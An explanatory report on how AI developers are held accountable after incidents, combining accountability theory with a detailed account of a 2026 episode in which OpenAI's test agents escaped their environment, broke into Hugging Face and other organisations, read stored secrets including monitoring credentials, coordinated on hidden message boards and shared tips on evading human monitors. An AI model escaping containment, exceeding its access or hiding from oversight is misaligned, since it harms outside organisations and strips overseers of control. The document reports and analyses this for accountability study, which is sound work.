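# Accountability after AI developer incidents: who is held responsible, by whom, and with what consequences

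## What it means to hold an AI developer accountable

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI systems and release them for others to use. Holding a developer accountable after its systems cause harm means reviewing what happened, assigning responsibility and deciding what follows. People use the word "accountability" for anything from a frank blog post to a prison sentence. AI systems can cause harm in ordinary use, and the newest ones can also cause harm before release, because developers now train and test agents, which use tools to carry out a long series of actions without a person approving each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

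In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside the limits its developer set in a way that could cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that legislators have mostly used narrower definitions. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) goes a little further by also covering a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious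 injury. An agent that escapes from a test and injures nobody may fall outside both definitions, in which case neither law's incident rules require the developer to report it.

### Actor, forum and consequence

AI researchers often borrow their definition of accountability from public administration. Mark Bovens described it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. He was writing about European Union institutions and wanted a definition narrow enough for an observer to check whether a given arrangement qualifies.

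Suppose a developer's agent deletes files on another company's server. The actor is whoever has to answer for this, whether an engineer, a manager or the developer as a whole. The forum is the person or body to which the actor answers, and Bovens counts superiors, journalists, parliaments, courts and audit offices. The actor's obligation to the forum may come from a statute or be taken on voluntarily. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and, after a failure, has to explain and justify it, including why the agent had permission to delete files and who thought that acceptable. The forum can then ask about gaps in the account and about the conduct itself. It then passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

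Judgment requires a standard. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists the standard as a separate required element. AI developers often write much of the standard themselves. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens argues that the definition should also include consequences, because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from handing over information at one's own discretion. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, cannot formally punish anyone, and because a forum may also approve or reward. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament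 then puts pressure on the minister.

By this definition, a published post-mortem (a written review of what happened, why, and what will change) provides only part of accountability. It can explain the incident, sometimes in great technical detail. But a company that publishes one on its website is addressing the general public, and no member of the public can compel it to answer a follow-up question. Nobody has to judge the account, and the company need not face any consequences if the account is thin. Bovens treats this kind of transparency as a precondition of accountability, since a court or regulator can only question what it knows about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of internal records that name the person behind each decision. It argues that such a record makes someone answerable, but that the name serves no real purpose if the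 record can change nothing.

A developer can face several forums at once. Bovens distinguishes political forums (elected representatives, voters, the media), legal ones (courts), administrative ones (auditors and inspectors), professional ones (peers and disciplinary tribunals) and social ones (interest groups, customers, the public). Each applies its own criteria, so a company might satisfy a court and still fail before a legislature. Bovens is doubtful about social forums because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. Professional accountability also looks weak in AI. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals and found a recurring lack of awareness of, or contact with, the standards meant to govern their work. AI engineers also have no close equivalent to the disciplinary tribunal that a doctor can expect to face after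 a grave error.

### Consequences from soft to hard

A sanction is soft if it has no legal force and hard if somebody can enforce it. The table lists them from softest to hardest. Anthropic's promise and the Cresson case are real; the other examples are hypothetical.

| Consequence | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Soft | A newspaper faults a developer for disclosing a break-in late |
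| Apology | Soft | A chief executive apologises to the company whose servers an agent entered |
| Voluntary commitment | Soft | Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access in September 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount |
| Self-imposed pause | Soft | A developer suspends its cybersecurity tests until engineers have rebuilt the test environment |
| Fine | Hard | A regulator fines a developer for failing to report an incident on time |
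| Damages | Hard | A court makes a developer pay the company whose files its agent deleted |
| Injunction | Hard | A court orders a developer to withdraw a model |
| Loss of permit | Hard | A transport authority withdraws a driverless-taxi company's permit |
| Dismissal | Hard | A board removes the executive who approved an unsafe test |
| Prosecution | Hard | Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, came before a Belgian criminal court after corruption allegations, in an example from Bovens |

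The sanctions are ordered by enforceability, which is a poor guide to their severity. Bovens notes that publicity alone wrecked Cresson's public image and career, which he classes as an informal consequence. A long voluntary pause could easily cost a developer more than a modest fine, but the developer can decide when to end it. A fine or lost permit usually falls on the company, while a dismissal always falls on a person.

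Repairing an AI system is separate from penalizing its developer, and either may happen without the other. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes accountability as a process in which "updates", meaning changes to the AI system, are their own stage after judgment and sanction.

### Cause, prevention, liability and punishment

Much confusion after an incident comes from treating four questions as one: what caused it, who could have prevented it, who is legally liable, and who should be punished. The answers can differ widely, as they did in an incident that Nguyen and colleagues examined in 2026. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. After a maintainer rejected the proposal, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him.

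Neither the operator nor outside observers could establish why the agent did this. The operator could have stopped it, in the researchers' view, and OpenClaw's default template encouraged the agent to adopt a human-like persona. The software's licence disclaims liability for everyone along the supply chain, though a court could decide otherwise. There was also no obvious target for punishment, because a program cannot be fined or imprisoned and nobody could identify the operator for more than a week.

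In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguishes causal from volitional responsibility. A person is causally responsible if their act or omission contributed to the outcome, and volitionally responsible if they could have done otherwise. Dozens of people may have contributed to an outcome, and picking one of them out as "the" cause already involves a judgment about what that person's job required.

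Two excuses are common in large organisations. Thompson rejects the first, "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because every possible substitute could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible. He accepts the second, ignorance, only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish fast. By the same reasoning, a manager at an AI developer could not avoid responsibility by saying that nobody predicted an agent's exact route out of a test environment if escapes in general were a known risk.

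Courts in most Western countries can hold a company liable for a collective outcome without first working out which employee did what, as Bovens points out. Punishing individuals demands more care, because the penalty ought to match each person's own contribution. A company can therefore owe damages even when none of its staff deserves dismissal. Conversely, an engineer who hides a near miss may deserve a penalty even though nobody suffered a loss or can sue.

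### Three patterns and how to test for them

Critics of large organisations often complain that nobody takes the blame, that reviews are done for show and that insiders protect each other. These complaints describe real patterns, but as accusations they are nearly impossible to refute. They become useful once someone says beforehand what evidence would count against them.

Diffuse blame is responsibility spread over so many people, firms or causes that nobody answers for the outcome. The idea goes back to Thompson (1980), who argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this "the problem of many hands". He thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody equally, both distorted the notion of responsibility.

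Thompson's later essay uses the 9/11 Commission as an example. Its members interviewed hundreds of people, wrote a 567-page report and deliberately assigned no individual blame. They described management failures in phrases such as "Information was not shared", without indicating who had failed to share it. One of the co-chairs later explained, plausibly, that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson objects mainly on the practical ground that readers can't tell which office needs redesigning unless they know who withheld the information.

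Blame for an incident is diffuse if an outsider with access to the full review cannot match each contributing decision to a person or office that had the authority to decide otherwise, or if each party blames another and no forum settles the matter. It is not diffuse if every important decision has an owner who has had to answer for it. The owner's authority must be real, since Nguyen and colleagues describe arrangements in which the person formally responsible had no power to intervene. A long list of causes is not enough to show that blame is diffuse. Thompson concedes that the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm. He proposes appointing specific people in advance to watch for structural defects, so that someone is responsible for a later failure to act.

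Ceremonial accountability has the outward forms of review and apology but no effect on decisions, posts or money. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not the procedures work. These procedures often conflict with daily work, so organisations let their work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, data on results disappear from view, and inspection becomes a ritual. Outsiders such as boards, accreditors and government agencies accept credentials and categories at face value because that is more comfortable than checking them.

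Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People inside a decoupled organisation may be sincere and work hard to put things right, so the test should be based on effects rather than motives. A review is ceremonial if, some months later, the same people approve the same kinds of test with the same budget and powers, and the organisation has published no figure that could show failure. The reform that followed the September 11 inquiry comes close. A new National Intelligence Director was to coordinate the agencies but, in Thompson's account, never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job needed. A review is more than ceremony if it demonstrably changed something important to the organisation, such as a launch date or a budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a usable measure, the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them, along with a power to stop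 that has been used or tested under independent observation. A company may honestly report that it has not yet stopped anything. Dissent that staff record only after the decision should not count.

Insider rehabilitation means keeping a person implicated in a failure in authority, or returning them to it. The term has no comparable founding text. The nearest idea is Thompson's remark that organisations sometimes allow people to "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Keeping someone on can also be right, for instance because the evidence clears them or because the organisation has a just culture, which punishes recklessness and concealment but not honest error. Staying in post is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that someone escaped accountability.

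Insider rehabilitation occurs when the record ties a person to a specific failure within their control, and that person keeps or regains comparable authority without an independent finding justifying it. A lasting loss of authority would be evidence against it, as would a reasoned decision by an independent forum that the person acted acceptably. An outsider can check most of this from job titles, dates and reporting lines, but only if someone has first established who decided what. When blame is diffuse, insider rehabilitation is almost impossible to prove or disprove because no one has been tied to the failure.

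There are three competing views about what should follow an AI incident. Supporters of review without blame hold that people disclose errors only when it is safe to do so, and that punishment leads them to hide useful information. Many developers favour self-correction. They argue that the company that built the system understands it best, so it should publish what went wrong, fix it and pause voluntarily where necessary. Others want named managers to answer for their decisions to a body that can impose a penalty, because they believe commercial pressure will otherwise prevail. The disagreement is sharpest over who investigates, what regulators and courts have actually imposed, which people lose or keep their posts, and whether any of it prevents a repeat.

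## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who knew what, and when

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to decide which safeguards they need. During these tests in July 2026, agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke into that company's production systems. The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's infrastructure. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

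Most of the evidence about what people at OpenAI knew comes from a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), and a 37-page technical report with a fuller chronology. OpenAI published both on 26 August 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, is OpenAI's own.

### Before the intrusion

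The first warning came around 26 May, when OpenAI was training several new research models and an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or what, if anything, it decided. OpenAI's account does not show that anyone outside the team heard about the warning at the time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company knew from then on that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet, which is fair if what one team knows counts as what the company knows.

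On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", and the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff "determined" this, but OpenAI's word, "advised", leaves open who received the advice and whether that person could have overruled it. The responders also missed that agents had obtained administrator access to an internal software service on 26 June.

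That service crashed late on 4 July under heavy agent activity. On 5 July, the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, responders discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, they had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI reported the main flaw to JFrog, the software's developer, the same day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

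The restart was probably the most consequential decision before the intrusion, and OpenAI has explained it least. The technical report covers it in one sentence, "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", with no mention of a person, role or committee. OpenAI adds that, at the time, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

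This is hard to reconcile with the earlier dates. Responders had identified the message board only eight days before, and an internal team had seen it in May. Some people at OpenAI knew about the board, but those deciding what to repair apparently did not, and neither document explains why nobody told them. They seem to have treated the episode as an ordinary security problem with one server. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, and by the end of 8 July agents had regained internet access and created a new one.

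Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had spent the week repairing damage done by its own agents, yet nothing in its account suggests that anyone suspected a connection.

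A monitoring alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Before then, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including, as Axios noted, credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with the break-in. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

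Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Staff then found another saved copy from the same family still in light use, so the 23 July report was evidently incomplete. They shut that copy down on 29 July.

The dates give these intervals:

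| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First staff observation, about 26 May | Intrusion begins, 11 July | 46 |
| First staff observation, about 26 May | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 56 |
| On-call staff advise against stopping, 27 June | Intrusion begins, 11 July | 14 |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Intrusion begins, 11 July | 4 |
| Intrusion begins, 11 July | OpenAI connects it to its agents, 20 July | 9 |
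| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | 5 |
| OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | OpenAI halts the main model, 25 July | 5 |
| OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | Technical report, 26 August | 36 |

OpenAI quickly disclosed the incident once it understood what had happened. It made the public announcement 56 days after the first observation, but only one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident.

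### How OpenAI explained the failure

In the technical report, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were impossible tasks in the test, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their original goals. It attributed the escape to previously unknown flaws in supporting software.

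These causes may all be real, but they concern models, tasks and software, and people chose the conditions of the test. The impossible tasks, for instance, were visible in OpenAI's own results. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The *Fortune* reporter Emily Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the experts who built ExploitGym had speculated that a few tasks had no solution. OpenAI tests with reduced safeguards because it wants to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, but it has not said whether someone decided to run the tests without the reasoning monitor or whether the question never came up.

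The earlier incidents also make "outlier" a doubtful description. Agents had reached the internet without permission in May, taken administrator control of a server in June and crashed it in July. Under Thompson's standard, it matters only whether mistakes of that kind were probable. After 5 July another escape of some sort surely was, even though the exact combination of events at Hugging Face may well have been rare. California's attorney general went further in a November lawsuit and called the intrusion foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

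OpenAI did concede that it had missed warnings. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, published the same day, says they "should have triggered an earlier response", which implies that someone fell short of a standard. The blog post is also more open about the cause, listing weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated and responded to early warnings among the contributing factors.

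Neither document identifies anyone who fell short. Both refer to the people involved only as "an internal team", "on-call response staff", "responders" and "leaders", without names or job titles. OpenAI is far more precise about its agents, and the technical report ends with a table of events timed to the minute. Neither the table nor the blog post's 16-entry timeline includes what the team saw in late May or the decision of 27 June. Both show when agents first got online and when the server crashed, but not that employees had noticed anything in between.

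OpenAI's published account therefore leaves it mostly unclear who was to blame. OpenAI does not identify who supervised the late May team, whom the on-call staff advised on 27 June, or who was responsible for the 7 July restart. It could have described roles and reporting lines without naming employees, and it may know internally who was responsible. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over a different matter, alleging that they had improperly shared sensitive information, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Their dismissal became public on 1 October.

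In the technical report's plan of action, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", meaning which roles have the authority to make decisions when a model does something its developer did not intend. The decisions it lists include pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, telling affected parties and approving a restart. These are almost exactly the decisions that OpenAI handled badly or left unexplained between May and July. The promise reads as an indirect admission that not everyone knew in June who had the authority to stop a test.

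The blog post adds a rule that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have required a pause on 27 June, because the alert was genuine, but only if someone had classed it as severe enough. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered that alert, because OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors and the alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool. On 19 July, the rule would have cut the response time from five and a half hours to about half an hour, again assuming the alert was classed as severe enough.

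OpenAI postponed the question of why the warnings led to no action. Its technical report said the company was "separately continuing to review our processes for responding to alignment incidents". That review would presumably cover who heard about the message board, who approved the restart and what they knew. By late 2026 there was no sign that OpenAI had published the review.

### What outsiders found missing

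Calls for more information had begun within days of the disclosure. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on 23 July that the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report and said its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee it.

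Early questions were mostly about the AI models. The security company Penligent, for example, listed eight things OpenAI had yet to disclose, such as which models took part, how they got out and what they accessed. None concerned what employees had known beforehand, which is understandable because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew about the warnings in May and June.

Hugging Face was more forthcoming than OpenAI at first. By 29 July it had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also got into accounts on four other services, which it did not name, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (The Straits Times, 2026).

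Forlini still found gaps in OpenAI's full report, which appeared in August. It omitted the prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, and the company did not respond when she asked about it. It also contained no code, unlike Hugging Face's report, and left out the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. The missing prompt is the more serious omission because it would show what the researchers had asked for and whether they had set any limits. The complaint about messages is weaker, since OpenAI quoted an early one in the report and many others in its blog post the same day.

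Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised the technical report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. The blog post partly answers the complaint about models but not the one about employees. Staff may have had a good reason to let the test run on 27 June. Perhaps they believed that other barriers would hold, or had seen similar behaviour before and thought it harmless. Outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was a defensible misjudgment or carelessness without knowing the staff's reasons.

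The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research could not fill this gap, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Internal records might eventually fill it, since The Next Web reports that 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

### The incidents that came out later

The Hugging Face incident turned out to be the most serious of many. In early September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used its pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. In the blogger Simon Willison's timeline, agents began posting links there on 24 May, a moderator started cleaning up on 2 June, and about 13,000 edits followed in the week after 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief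 burst at the start of July.

Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. Fortune also reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. If Willison is right, someone at the company knew by 22 June that agents were leaving messages for one another on an outside website. Five days later, on-call staff saw agents using a message board and advised letting them continue. The visits are only circumstantial evidence and do not show who was looking or whom they told.

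OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced in full. The company said it had considered the edits an example of misalignment similar to ones it had already described in public. It had historically treated misalignment as a research matter and reported it in publications about its models, but had used its security procedures for the Hugging Face incident because that incident harmed outsiders' systems. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework. Engadget also cites a Reuters account that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face.

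OpenAI's explanation may also partly account for what happened in May. If staff regarded agents' unauthorised messages as a research curiosity, they had no obvious reason to tell the people who handled break-ins. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that such behaviour does not always fit its usual safety or security categories. The missed warning would then be a failure of organisation more than of any one person's judgment, but somebody was still responsible for how the company sorted and passed on such reports.

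Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where they made nearly 30 edits between May and July. OpenAI told ITPro that it was still reviewing its agents' activity and prioritizing the cases that affected others most severely (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). By mid-September it had identified about two dozen incidents, according to an informed source cited in Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, which relays *Guardian* reporting.

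On 23 September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed at the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government portal containing medical data. The break-in had happened in June, before the one at Hugging Face. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had sought information from several US government bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and had in some cases tried to bypass websites' security. It also admitted that agents had passed 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside sites. The users had allowed OpenAI to train models on their data, but the company accepted that this use was inappropriate.

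By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Steffen Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four were Australian government bodies. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of records and expected the work to take months. The figure of 100 counts organisations that received a notice, and OpenAI expected some of them to conclude that the agents had only read information meant for the public.

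OpenAI has named few of the affected organisations. It said many had asked not to be named, and that it preferred to give each one the facts and let it decide whether to go public, according to Deschide.md's *Boţii OpenAI au intervenit neautorizat pe site-urile mai multor agenţii guvernamentale*, which draws on the BBC. This is considerate towards the organisations, but outsiders cannot check the count or judge how serious the cases were.

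Outsiders have been able to do some of the investigating themselves. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, began investigating in late September and found within days that agents had accessed data from 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that most of the data was public. The activity ran from March to 20 September. It appears to have started before the period covered by OpenAI's report, whose table of events begins on 20 April, and it continued for two months after the Hugging Face disclosure.

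On 23 October, OpenAI still put the number of notified organisations at "more than 100", in a statement that also said it was resuming its most advanced training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is the latest published count. Few new cases may have turned up in four weeks, or OpenAI may have repeated an old figure while its search went on.

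In November, five people told Reuters that employees had warned for years about weak internal security, and that the warnings had reached executives and the board. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), they said that access to internal documents was too wide and that researchers often changed testing tools without a thorough security check each time. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks its internal tools and keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems. The warnings were not about this incident, so they are not evidence that executives knew about the message board in May or June. But they make it harder for OpenAI's leaders to argue that they had no reason to doubt the company's internal controls.

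## The case for reviewing incidents without blame

In May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board, but the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about it in early July. The French industrial safety institute ICSI, in *The essentials for a just and fair culture* (2026), calls it "organisational silence" when staff have information but nobody passes it up to the people who decide. Supporters of blame-free review regard fear as a common cause of such silence, though nothing OpenAI has published suggests that fear kept the team quiet.

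### Bad apples and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason distinguished two ways of explaining an error. The person approach blames whoever was closest to it for being careless, forgetful or inattentive. The system approach examines the conditions in which that person worked, on the assumption that people make mistakes even in the best organisations. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises Reason's argument that blaming an individual is easier and more satisfying than blaming an institution, but separates the mistake from its setting. The conditions that led to the mistake then remain in place for the next person.

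Reason called errors and rule-breaking by front-line workers active failures. These can result from latent failures, or latent conditions, which include poor management decisions and flawed technology, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. At OpenAI, running hacking tests without the reasoning monitor would count as a latent condition. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June to let the run continue would be an active failure, but replacing those staff would not have put the monitor in place.

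In *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a 2012 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, John Allspaw explains how his employer Etsy, an online marketplace, reviewed its failures. He argues that an engineer's action must have made sense to the engineer at the time, or the engineer would have done something else. A reviewer who says only what the engineer should have done has therefore explained very little. Allspaw borrows the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's name for the opposing belief, the "Bad Apple Theory", which holds that an organisation gets rid of error by removing the people who err.

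Allspaw also cites Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, on what people believe before an accident. They may think that the accident cannot happen, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the likely benefit is well worth the risk. Threats can do little about the first two beliefs, because someone who sees no danger has no reason to take more care. The case against punishment is weaker for the third, because someone who is already weighing risk against benefit can weigh a penalty too.

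### How a blameless review runs

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on keeping large online services running, recommends deciding in advance which events require a review. Typical triggers are lost data, an outage that users notice, or a fault that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event may also request a review, which makes it harder for a manager to avoid reviewing an embarrassing event.

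In a blameless review, the participants first build a shared timeline, as Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes. Engineers who contributed to the failure explain what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they expected and assumed. Management promises not to punish them for this account. The group then looks for weaknesses in the organisation that made the mistake likely and agrees on how to fix them.

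A later Google chapter with the same title requires each of these repairs to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify. An alert that sounds when a set share of machines goes offline would qualify, but a plan to "make humans less error-prone" would not. Senior engineers check the draft for completeness, and the company circulates it widely, ideally within a week of the incident's end.

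Google illustrates the method with one of its own failures. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when the automated process failed partway, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to wipe was empty. Because of a bug, the software treated the empty list as every machine, and within minutes it had erased the disks of all servers of that type worldwide. Few users noticed, because other data centres took over while staff spent two days reinstalling the machines. A reviewer looking for a culprit could have stopped at the person who retried the process, but Google spent several weeks adding checks to the automation. The company says these changes dramatically reduced the reach of a similar incident three years later. It gives no figures for this, or for its broader claim that post-mortems have led to fewer outages.

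### Why people report or conceal

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how punishment can discourage reporting. Let c be the chance that management punishes someone who reports an error, P the penalty for the error, d the chance that management discovers a concealed error, and E the extra penalty for concealing it. Assume that management always punishes a concealed error once it finds out. Someone who cares only about penalties will report if

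cP < d(P + E).

Suppose that c = 0.5, P = 10, d = 0.1 and E = 20. The expected penalty is then 5 for reporting and 3 for concealing, so the person conceals. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Expected penalty for reporting | Expected penalty for concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Conceal |
| Punish fewer reports (c = 0.1) | 1 | 3 | Report |
| Punish concealment harder (E = 60) | 5 | 7 | Report |
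| Discover more concealed errors (d = 0.2) | 5 | 6 | Report |
| Double the penalty for errors (P = 20) | 10 | 4 | Conceal |

The last row matters most to the blame-free view. The condition for reporting can also be written as (c − d)P < dE. So if a report is more likely to bring punishment than a concealed error is to be discovered (c > d), a heavier penalty for errors makes concealment more attractive. Dismissing staff who raise concerns could also make concealment more attractive, by leading their colleagues to think a report is more likely to be punished.

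The model does not support abolishing punishment altogether. Two of the three changes that lead people to report leave the penalty for honest errors unchanged and either make concealment riskier or increase the penalty for it. Just culture combines the approaches by protecting people who report their errors and punishing those who conceal them.

The model also leaves out any effect of penalties on how often people make errors, as well as what staff expect a report to achieve. Immunity will not persuade people to report errors if they think reporting is pointless. A nurse interviewed for *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* had reported errors once or twice and never learned what the administration did about them.

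### Evidence from hospitals and aviation

In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected medication errors in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. She concluded that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them.

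Interviews supported her explanation. A second researcher, who did not know her results or hypotheses, also studied the units, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*. Nurses in the two units that reported the most mistakes said that mistakes were natural and that documenting them was normal. A nurse who had made an error in one of the punitive units described feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad," as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

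The study covered only eight units and did not assign managers at random. It is evidence that fear affects which errors come to light, but it cannot show that patients were safer in the open units. It also gives a reason not to rank AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose, because the developer that discloses the most may just have the staff most willing to report them.

Aviation regulators have offered formal protection to people who report incidents. The United States set up its first reporting system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, after a TWA airliner crashed near Washington in December 1974 and killed 92 people, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). The system offers limited immunity to people who report their own unintentional violations. Denmark provides better evidence about the effect of protection, because its regulator kept figures from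 before and after two rule changes.

In 1997 a freedom-of-information law made reporting riskier by forcing the Danish regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001, which made reporting compulsory and confidential and gave people who reported immunity from prosecution. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people have 72 hours to report, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report can lead to a fine, and breaching confidentiality is an offence. In the model's terms, the 2001 law lowered c and raised E.

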